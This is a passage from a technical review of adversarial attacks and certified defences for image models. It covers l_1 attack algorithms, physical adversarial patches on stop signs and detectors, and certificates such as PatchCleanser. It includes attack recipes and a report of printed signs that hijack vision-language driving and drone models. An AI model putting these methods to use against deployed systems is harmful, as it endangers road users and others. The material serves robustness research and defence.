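The valid range matters more for l_1 than for the other norms, because a budget of 12 is far larger than the most any single value can change. Croce and Hein simulated steps that, like SLIDE's, change fewer than 50 values. The two-stage method produced points deep inside the ball, while the exact projection kept them on its surface, where the strongest attacks are likely to be.

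Some early attacks used the Frank–Wolfe method to avoid projection. At each step, this method treats the loss as linear, finds the point in the allowed set that would then be best, and moves part of the way towards it. Since the set is convex, the attack never leaves it. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) and *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) both used it for l_1 on the grounds that exact projection was complicated, and both kept inputs within the valid range. Other Frank–Wolfe attacks optimised over the ball alone and clipped to the valid range afterwards, as Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) note in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*.

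Frank–Wolfe attacks tend to be sparse. *SAIF* (2022) explains that each corner of an l_1 ball is a change to a single value. If the valid range of pixel values doesn't constrain the attack, each step moves towards one corner, so ten steps from the original image can change at most ten values. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) compared ten steps of Frank–Wolfe and of PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.25, about a fiftieth of the usual one. Frank–Wolfe changed 2.8 values on average and PGD changed 2,957. Both attacks searched the same ball, so the difference came from the algorithm. At this small budget, accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 92.1% under Frank–Wolfe and to 94.2% under PGD.

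### How l_1-APGD works

Croce and Hein worked out the steepest step for the set that respects both limits. It takes the values in order of gradient size and pushes each to the end of its range until the budget runs out. For a random image and a budget of 12, this changes about 25 values, because a value has room for 0.5 on average. Such sparse steps would make slow progress, so their attack, l_1-APGD, begins with much wider steps and narrows them:

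1. Start with steps that change a fifth of all values, and a step size equal to the budget.
2. After each step, project exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the valid range.
3. At regular checkpoints, count the values changed in the best image so far, and let the next steps change two thirds as many.
4. If that number has fallen by 5% or less since the last checkpoint, divide the step size by 1.5, down to a tenth of the budget at most. Otherwise, return to the original step size and continue from the best image so far.

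A stronger version uses three times the budget for the first 30% of its iterations, twice the budget for the next 30%, and the true budget for the rest. The larger budgets help it find a good starting point for the final search.

Croce and Hein combined l_1-APGD with l_1 versions of FAB and Square Attack to form l_1-AutoAttack, and tested published CIFAR-10 defences at an l_1 budget of 12. Maini and colleagues had trained two of the models, AVG and MSD, against l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks together, and Madaan and colleagues had trained a third against the same attacks. The models by Xu and Yang and by Kim and colleagues were meant to resist l_infinity attacks. The table gives l_1 robust accuracy as a percentage.

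| Defence | Originally reported | Under l_1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0 | 46.8 |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0 | 46.5 |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6 | 7.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2 | 15.1 |

The last row is less certain, because Kim and colleagues could not share their model and Croce and Hein had to retrain it. All the new figures are still upper bounds. On 4 of the 12 models tested, five older attacks together beat l_1-AutoAttack by up to 0.7 points.

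Sparsity also matters in training. When Croce and Hein trained a model with ten-step SLIDE, it learned to withstand SLIDE, but its accuracy under l_1-APGD fell close to zero. They suspect that SLIDE's changes are all about equally sparse, so the model never trains on changes from the rest of the allowed set. Training with ten-step l_1-APGD avoided this and gave 60.3% robust accuracy, with 87.1% on clean images.

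### Do strong l_1 attacks need large single changes?

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l_1 budget and added a cap on how much any single colour value may change. They ran three attacks, l_1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN (which searches for the smallest successful change), against six ordinary models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The main l_1 budgets were 4 for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and model, they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 to find the tightest one that preserved at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

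A cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough in all 18 cases. With the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change shrank by a median of 80%. To measure how widely an attack spreads its changes, Shirian and colleagues used the effective support,

(sum of |δ_i|)² / (sum of δ_i²),

which equals n when n values change by equal amounts. Its median increase was 177%, so it nearly tripled.

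For one ImageNet model, capping the change to each value at 4/255 lowered the success of l_1-APGD only from 89.0% to 85.0%, although a total change of 20 under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 values. When Shirian and colleagues gave the uncapped attack the same total change as the capped attack on each image, the median effective support was 215 values without the cap and 1,770 with it. The capped images were also closer to the originals by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features and meant to follow human perception.

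The cap has to apply during the search, because clipping a finished attack discards budget that the search could have used elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, l_1-APGD succeeded 46.7% of the time and FMN 3.8% when their finished attacks were clipped at 16/255. Both reached about 92% when every projection enforced the cap. The two-stage projection in SLIDE loses budget in the same way.

The 97% figure depends on how good the uncapped attacks were. Against an ImageNet transformer, l_1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful attacks. At the chosen cap of 4/255, l_1-APGD succeeded on 67.3% of images, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate. The SLIDE comparison also favours the capped runs, because they used the exact projection while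 the uncapped runs used the original two-stage method. These problems affect the percentages more than the main finding, since the capped attacks still succeeded on most images.

Results varied more among adversarially trained models. The l_1-APGD attack kept 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255 on the model that Croce and Hein trained with l_1-APGD, and with a cap of 64/255 on the MSD model. On two transformers trained for l_infinity robustness, it did not keep 95% under any cap. This makes sense, because a tight cap forces the attacker to make the small changes that l_infinity training guards against.

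### How sparsity depends on the norm and the algorithm

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p from 1 to 2 on nine kinds of model and four image datasets. For each p, they set the attack budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value, making the attacks about equally damaging. They used l_1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for p of 1.01 and above.

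Boreiko and colleagues developed Auto-Frank-Wolfe to show people which changes would make a classifier choose a different label. They chose p = 1.5 because l_1 changes were too sparse, giving single pixels unnatural colours, and l_2 changes extended into the background. In their study, 18 participants judged 38.2% of the p = 1.5 images realistic, compared with 23.5% for l_1 and 33.8% for l_2.

Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, which both rise as more of the total change falls on fewer values. They also measured smoothness, for instance by how little blurring alters the change. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p grew, but peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1. The best compromise was usually a p between 1.3 and 1.5. Against adversarially trained models, attacks with p close to 1 had to change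 almost the whole image.

The change of algorithm makes the results near p = 1 hard to interpret. The norms for p = 1 and p = 1.01 are nearly the same, but sparsity and smoothness differed noticeably between them. Perturbations from l_1-APGD were less sparse than those from Auto-Frank-Wolfe on most models by the l_0 count. Duhme and colleagues contradict themselves about the Gini and Hoyer measures, describing l_1-APGD as less sparse in one passage and sparser in another.

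If the second description is right, it is compatible with the l_0 result, because the l_0 count gives a barely visible change the same weight as a large one. Here are two possible changes to a CIFAR-10 image, each with a total of 12:

| Change | Values changed (l_0) | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 values by 1, and 1,000 values by 0.001 | 1,011 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 200 values by 0.06 | 200 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

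The first is sparser by the Gini and Hoyer measures, but it changes five times as many values. Its 1,000 faint changes are each about a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase them.

The formulas of the two attacks may explain these faint changes. In an Auto-Frank-Wolfe step, a value with gradient size g changes by (g/t)^(1/(p − 1)), or by less if it reaches the end of its allowed range, where t is a threshold that depends on the budget. At p = 1.01 the exponent is 100, so a value whose gradient is 20% below the threshold would change by 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^−10, which is usually lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. l_1-APGD starts by changing a fifth of all values and may leave faint changes in many of them. Duhme and colleagues did not test this explanation.

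### What does an l_1 score say about few-pixel attacks?

A model that withstands every change within an l_1 budget of 12 also withstands every change to 12 colour values, and so to any four pixels. But a score under l_1-AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a model that scores 60% might fail on more than 40% of images when an attacker changes four pixels. A low score does not show that few-pixel attacks work, since the successful changes may cover hundreds of values. Among l_1 results, only a certificate would also guarantee robustness to few-pixel attacks.

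The usual few-pixel test lets the attacker change 20 pixels, for a total l_1 change of up to 60. An l_1 budget of 60 would allow all of these changes, but it would also let the attacker change every colour value by about 5/255, which makes it a much harder test. In Zhong and Liu's 20-pixel test, training against l_1 attacks helped more than training against l_infinity attacks, but far less than training against sparse-PGD.

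## What can an adversarial patch do, and what can be guaranteed against it?

An adversarial patch is a connected region of an image that the attacker may fill with anything, while the rest stays the same. This keeps the changes together, as a sticker on a real object would, whereas a pixel budget lets the attacker scatter them across the image.

A patch threat model has to fix the patch's size, shape, possible positions and content. Most research on guarantees allows one square covering about 2% of the image, at any position and with any content. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write this set as follows. Let r be a grid with 0 for each pixel inside the patch and 1 for each pixel outside it, and let R contain one such grid for every allowed position. The perturbation set of an image x is then

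{ r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ : r ∈ R, x′ any image },

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original picture outside the patch, and the second pastes in the attacker's pixels.

A 32 × 32 patch covers 1,024 pixels of a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture and fits in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. An attacker who could change any 1,024 pixels would have more than 10^2,000 ways to choose them. A defender can't check that many sets of pixels, but certificates against patches are practical because a few dozen masks are enough to cover every position of the patch.

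### How attackers design a patch

An attacker can tailor a patch to a single image or make a universal patch, which has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Either kind can be digital or printed. With a digital patch, the attacker edits the image file and sets the patch's pixel values exactly. A printed patch reaches the model through a printer, the lighting and a camera, which the attacker doesn't fully control.

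Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a patch that was both universal and printable. They used a method called expectation over transformation, which optimises the patch for its average effect under random conditions:

1. Draw a random photograph, position, size and rotation.
2. Resize and rotate the patch, then paste it into the photograph at that position.
3. Compute how each pixel of the patch affects the log-probability of the class that the attacker wants.
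4. Adjust the patch to raise this log-probability, and repeat with new random draws.

In symbols, the attack maximises over the patch p the average of

log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)),

where ŷ is the target class and A pastes the patch into image x at position l after transformation t. To prepare for changes in lighting, an attacker can also multiply the patch by a random brightness in step 2.

The logarithm favours patches that work at almost every position. Suppose patch A gives the target class a probability of 0.99 at one position in ten and 0.01 at the other nine, while patch B gives it 0.6 at all ten. The average log-probability is −4.1 for A and −0.5 for B, so B scores higher on the attack's objective.

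In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they stuck a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They argue that a classifier has to give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to pick the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. Patches trained on four networks and tested on a fifth had to be much larger to work reliably than a patch made for a single image and a known model. The printed patch also fooled a phone app to some extent, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

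Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. They averaged the attack's objective over photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial changes in brightness and cropping. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To place the stickers, they first optimised a change to the whole sign with an l_1 penalty, which concentrated the change on the most vulnerable areas. Then they restricted the attack to those areas and optimised again.

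The stickers made a classifier misread the sign in every photograph taken in the lab and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues had trained the classifier themselves and had white-box access to it. It labelled signs already cropped from the scene, whereas a car first has to find them.

### Do patches work on deployed systems?

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial cars. They reproduced three published attacks that aim to hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack against two public models and then tried it on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public model and car function.

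Of these, 28 failed in all three test runs and two succeeded in all three. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and one of them used the 2017 sticker method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between models. The attack with the best original figure, 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original code was public.

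They also found that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. If one of these cars detected a sign for a single second, it still acted on the sign after it had been hidden for a minute, and discarded it only after driving past the spot. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has a 90% chance of success at each, independently of the others, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because the attack needs to succeed only once. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it does so about 65% of the time.

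When Wang and colleagues accounted for cars' memory of signs, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model. But memory can't explain all the road results, because every attack failed on the car without it, and the car that the attacks fooled has it.

More recent measurements cover object detectors and vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether a patch on a person's body stops a model from drawing a correct box around that person. For each of 11 models they optimised one universal patch, with random rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%. Even a plain grey square can hide part of a person, so they counted only images in which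 the model still found the person when a grey square of the same size was used.

The patches succeeded on 18.2% to 78.3% of these images against the six detectors, and on 9.2% to 57.7% against the five vision-language models. The table gives results for six of the models, with the failures split by type, as percentages of the images counted.

| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
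|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| GDINO-Base (detector) | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| YOLO-World (detector) | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (vision-language) | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

A misplaced box may be worse than a missing one, because it is hard to distinguish from a correct detection in later stages of the system. Whether the attack removes a box or misplaces it depends largely on the model's output format. InternVL3-2B begins each box with a special marker, and the attack can suppress the box by making this marker unlikely. Qwen3-VL-2B and MiniCPM-V 4.6 write coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack can usually only move the box.

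The low failure rates of these two models may therefore partly reflect an attack poorly suited to them. When Liang and colleagues reworded the request for a box, MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on 42.7% of images instead of 9.2%, although they had optimised the patch for the original wording. However, the patches were digital and the attacker had full access to each model, which makes these tests easier for the attacker than the tests on cars. Patches can also lose their effect when the model changes. Some test photographs show people wearing shirts with patterns that earlier researchers designed to defeat older detectors. Without a new patch, all 11 models found the person in at least 95% of these photographs.

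Patches can transfer well between closely related models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch optimised on one robot-control model cut the success rate of a modified version of that model from 98.25% to 5.75% on simulated tasks.

A patch can also contain readable text. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes experiments by Burbano and colleagues, who optimised the wording, colour and placement of signs so that vision-language models would treat them as instructions. A driving model followed the signs in 81.8% of tests, in one case selecting a left turn while pedestrians were crossing. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign made a drone select a crowded roof over an empty one 68.1% of the time.

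### How PatchCleanser certifies an image

These attacks give only upper bounds on robustness, while PatchCleanser gives a lower bound. It works with any image classifier and requires the defender to assume a maximum patch size. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the patch is.

If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask has to be

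m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For any patch, some mask starts at the same column or at most s − 1 columns before it, and that mask must still reach the patch's last column. Take a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image, with s = 5. The masks are 9 pixels wide and start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, where the last one is flush with the edge. A patch on columns 7 to 11 then lies inside the mask on columns 5 to 13. With the same spacing for rows, 6 × 6 = 36 masks cover all 784 positions of the patch.

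The defence doesn't know which mask hides the patch. A majority vote over the 36 masked copies would not work, because most masks leave at least part of the patch visible. PatchCleanser uses two rounds instead:

1. Classify the 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask. If none of the second masks changes the label, output that label.
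3. If no copy passes this test, output the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". In the first round, the classifier labels 34 masked copies "speed limit", one "stop" because its mask hides the patch, and one "yield" because its mask hides half the patch. In the second round, one of the masks added to the "yield" copy hides the whole patch, so the label changes to "stop" and the defence discards "yield". The "stop" copy has no visible patch, and adding a second mask leaves its label unchanged, so the defence outputs "stop".

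This works only if the classifier still recognises the sign behind two masks, so the certificate checks its predictions on a clean image with a known label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks and 36 cases where both masks are the same, which makes 666 predictions. If all 666 are correct, PatchCleanser outputs the correct label no matter what patch of the assumed size the attacker adds, where they put it, or how much they know about the defence.

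Why is it enough to check the clean image? Call the mask that hides the patch M. Once M is in place, the patched image and the clean image are identical, so every prediction with M, alone or with another mask, is among the 666 that the defender has already checked. The defence can produce an output in three ways, and none of them can give a wrong label:

- If all the labels agree in the first round, they agree with the label under M, which is correct.
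- If a minority label survives the second round, M was one of the second masks. The prediction with M is correct, so the surviving label must be correct too.
- If the defence falls back on the majority label, suppose that label were wrong. The copy masked by M would then be in the minority. All its second-round labels would be correct and would agree, so the defence would have output the correct label in step 2.

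Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image. Using a vision transformer (a network that divides the picture into small blocks and relates them to one another), it certified 62.1% of test images. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. The best earlier certified defence in their comparison certified 26.0% of images and had a clean accuracy of 54.6%. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, or 25 pixels at the original size.

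### Why traffic signs are harder

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to a German data set with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The patch covered 2.4% of the image, and the 36 masks were those in the example above, scaled up for larger images. With ordinary training, the defence certified only 1.7% of images for a small network and 4.8% for the larger ResNet-50.

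The masks cause this problem. A 9 × 9 mask has more than three times the area of a 5 × 5 patch, and the digits or symbol that identify a sign are usually near the centre. The small network's error rate was about 3% with a single mask near the edge, but between 50% and 59% with any one of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing the more central masks more often. This mask-aware training leaves the defence unchanged, so the proof still holds. *PatchCleanser* had already used training with random blank squares, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) deals with the same problem. The table gives the results in percentages. To produce the attacked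 images, Saxena and colleagues optimised a patch for each one at a random position.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Accuracy on attacked images with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8 | 72.8 | 1.7 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2 | 80.9 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1 | 74.6 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

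By the last two columns, robust accuracy is between 60.0% and 85.7% for the ResNet-50 with mask-aware training. The upper figure is probably too high, because the attack targeted the network without its defence and did not choose the patch's position. With ordinary training, the defence lowered accuracy on attacked images, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the ResNet-50, because the network misclassified so many masked signs.

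The study used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, trained each network once per method and tested only digital patches. Having only one run matters little for gains of more than 50 points, but the results don't show how the defence performs on photographs of real stickers.

### The cost of a certificate

More masks allow a smaller stride, so each mask can be smaller and hide less of the object. In the 32 × 32 example, one mask for each of the 784 patch positions would shrink the masks to the size of the patch, but checking all pairs would take 307,720 predictions per image instead of 666. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 62.2% with 36 masks, at 672 milliseconds per image. A setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds per image and had a certified accuracy of 44.3%.

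PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network on every masked copy. An older family of defences runs the network only once and restricts how much of the picture each of its internal features can depend on. This region is the feature's receptive field. If it is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in a row, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, if each feature depends on a strip 16 pixels wide and the strips lie side by side, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 3 of the 14 strips in an ImageNet picture. The defence then has to neutralise only these few features. But a network that sees the picture in narrow pieces is also less accurate.

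*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. The early layers of its network have small receptive fields and run once. Double masking then hides some of the resulting features instead of parts of the image, so only the later layers have to run many times. The defender can trade speed for accuracy by moving the split between early and later layers. The table shows results on ImageNet against a 2% patch, all on the same graphics card.

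| Defence | Images per second | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 191.7 | 83.7 | 0 |
| PatchCURE, masking after the last layer | 189.9 | 78.3 | 44.2 |
| PatchCURE, masking after layer 9 of 12 | 58.4 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 12.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 |
| PatchCleanser, strongest setting | 2.1 | 82.5 | 61.1 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE is about 90 times as fast as the strongest PatchCleanser setting and almost as fast as a network with no defence, but it loses about 4 points of clean accuracy and 17 points of certified accuracy. *CertMask* (2025) uses a different set of masks and reports that the computation needed for certification grows only linearly, whereas double masking has to check every pair of masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several correct labels.

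### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

The certificates so far start from a clean image with a known label. A defender can use them to measure what share of test images is safe, but a system in use receives images without labels, and some may already contain a patch. The defender could instead require the predictions on all the masked copies to match the classifier's prediction on the unmasked image. If the clean version of an image had a certificate, this check will never certify a patched version that fools the classifier, because the copy whose mask hides the patch still gets the correct label, which differs from the prediction on the unmasked image.

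Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, solve this with up to four masks at a time. Their defence first tries to work out whether the image contains a patch:

1. If no pair of masks changes the prediction, treat the image as clean and output the prediction.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask after which no two further masks change the prediction. If there is one, it has probably hidden a patch, so output the label under that mask.
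3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks with the same property, in case there are two patches.
4. If that fails too, output the original prediction.

An image that stops at step 1 gets a certificate if no three masks change its prediction. An image that stops at step 2 gets one if there is a mask after which no three further masks change the prediction. Either certificate guarantees that adding another patch to the image would not change the output.

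This is useful because the guarantee also covers the original clean image. Pasting the original pixels back over the attacker's patch counts as adding another patch, so it doesn't change the output. The certified label is therefore the one the defence would have given the clean image. That label could still be wrong if the defence misclassifies the clean image.

The extra masks are necessary because a second patch may lie elsewhere in the image. A set of 36 masks has 66,711 combinations of up to four.

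Zhou and colleagues tested the defence on 500 ImageNet pictures attacked with a 16 × 16 patch, about 0.5% of the image. Among the pictures on which the patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert output the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%. With a 32 × 32 patch, this fell to 24.8%. As expected, PatchCURE certified none of these pictures at either patch size, but with the smaller patch it classified 67.6% of the attacked set correctly, compared with 62.4% for MRCert.

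MRCert's stricter conditions also mean that it certifies fewer clean images. For the 32 × 32 patch, it certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet images, while PatchCURE certified 53.4%. Zhou and colleagues could prove in advance for only 15.6% of the images that both the clean image and every patched version of it would receive a certificate. However, a user of PatchCURE cannot tell from an image alone whether the output for it is protected.

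### What the certificates leave out

A certificate covers only patches up to the assumed size. The defender can assume a larger patch without losing much clean accuracy. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 80% even for a patch of 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. But the masks grow with the patch, and certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for the 112 × 112 one.

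The shape of a patch also matters, because a mask designed for a 22 × 22 pixel square cannot cover a 2 × 224 strip, even though the strip has fewer pixels. *PatchCleanser* shows that six mask shapes are enough for all rectangles covering up to 1% of an ImageNet picture. With these masks, certified accuracy was 49.8% on 500 test images, compared with 68.2% for square patches only.

If the attacker may use two patches, the defence needs two masks wherever it previously needed one, and certification requires checking combinations of four masks. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of the same 500 images against two patches each covering 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. The stop sign attack used several separate stickers, so a certificate for one small patch would not have covered it.

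The guarantee also requires every pixel outside the patch to match the certified image. If an attacker adds a patch and changes the other pixels by even 1/255, the proof no longer applies, because hiding the patch no longer produces an image that the defender has checked. The same is true if the patch casts a shadow beyond its edge.

These certificates apply to classifiers that label a whole picture, while a car has to find signs in a much larger scene. The area of a sticker in the camera's view roughly quadruples each time the distance halves, so a sticker that covers 0.1% of the frame at 50 metres covers about 1.6% at 12.5 metres.

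## Can one model resist several norms at once?

A union threat model lets the attacker pick a different kind of change for each image. In work on several norms, the attacker usually chooses among the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity balls and can use the full budget of the chosen ball. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change allowed by any of the three balls.

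Union accuracy depends on whether the model fails on the same images in all three balls, so the three separate scores alone do not determine it. In this five-image example, "yes" means the model withstands every change in the ball.

| Image | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | yes | no |
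| E | no | yes | no | no |
| Score | 60% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-norm score, and here it is far below that score. For two norms, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, write the union error as the error under the harder norm plus the share of images that withstand the harder norm but fail under the easier one. If every image that fails under the easier norm also fails under the harder one, the second term is zero and union accuracy equals the lower score. If no image fails under both norms, two scores of 50% give a union accuracy of zero.

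When researchers measure union accuracy with attacks, a weak attack in just one norm can make it too high.

### Why no ball covers the others

Each change in this table uses up exactly one of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, which are in the last row.

| Change | l_infinity size | l_2 size | l_1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| one value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
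| all 3,072 values by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| 12 values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| usual budget | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |

For every pair of balls, each allows at least one change in the table that the other forbids.

Training against one norm leaves a model vulnerable to attacks in other norms. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, against l_infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 48.1% under l_infinity attacks but only 6.3% under l_1 attacks, so its union accuracy was at most 6.3%.

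### A task on which the norms conflict

One might hope to close such gaps by training on all the norms. Tramèr and Boneh showed that for some data this cannot work, however good the training. Their artificial task has two labels, one strong feature and many weak ones:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The strong feature x_0 equals y with probability p_0 and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

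Suppose d = 10,000, α = 2 and p_0 = 0.95, so η is 0.02. A classifier that uses only x_0 is right 95% of the time. One that takes the sign of the weak features' sum is right about 97.7% of the time, because the sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100.

An l_infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can hardly move x_0 but can shift every weak feature far enough to reverse its mean, which cuts the second classifier's accuracy to about 2.3%. An l_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the sum by only 2, which makes almost no difference to the second classifier. But the same budget can flip x_0 from +1 to −1, so the first classifier's accuracy falls to zero.

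No classifier can combine the two features in a way that avoids this problem. The l_1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of an input with label +1, and the l_infinity attacker can raise each weak feature of an input with label −1 by 2η. In both cases x_0 is then −1 with probability p_0, and the weak features have a mean of +η. The two attacked inputs follow the same distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. A classifier's average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 1/2, no better than always answering +1, and its union error is at least as high as this average.

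The theorem covers every classifier, including nonlinear ones, so more training data would not help. But it assumes this exact distribution, an l_infinity budget of 2η and an l_1 budget of 2. Under other settings of the same task, Tramèr and Boneh show that a nonlinear model can withstand both attacks. They also note that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The theorem therefore proves that norms can conflict, but experiments are needed to measure how much they conflict on photographs.

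They proved a similar result for l_infinity changes and small rotations or shifts of the image. If the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend adversarial training to several norms. Both attack each training image once per norm. "Max" then trains on the attacked version with the highest loss, and "avg" trains on all of them. If the losses for one image are 0.4, 1.1 and 2.3, "max" trains on the version with a loss of 2.3, whereas "avg" minimises the mean of the three, about 1.27. "Max" targets union accuracy directly. With three norms, either method takes about three times as much computation as training against one.

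The CIFAR-10 experiments used two norms and smaller budgets than usual, 4/255 in l_infinity and about 7.8 in l_1. Models trained separately for each norm reached 71.0% accuracy under l_infinity attacks and 66.2% under l_1 attacks. Without any conflict between the norms, a single model could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%. The "max" model reached 61.1% and the "avg" model 59.4%, so at these budgets the conflict lowered the best union accuracy by only about five points. The best model's average accuracy over the two attacks was 64.1%, close to its union accuracy, which means that most images withstood either both attacks or neither.

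Results were worse on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, because of gradient masking. The networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which defends well against l_infinity attacks when most pixels are black. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel gets there, so PGD has no direction in which to search. Training on PGD-style attacks then favoured gradient masking. The model withstood these attacks well, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

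### Multi steepest descent

Both strategies run a separate attack inside each ball. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead built a single attack that can switch between norms at every step. Multi steepest descent, or MSD, works like this:

1. Start with no change, δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
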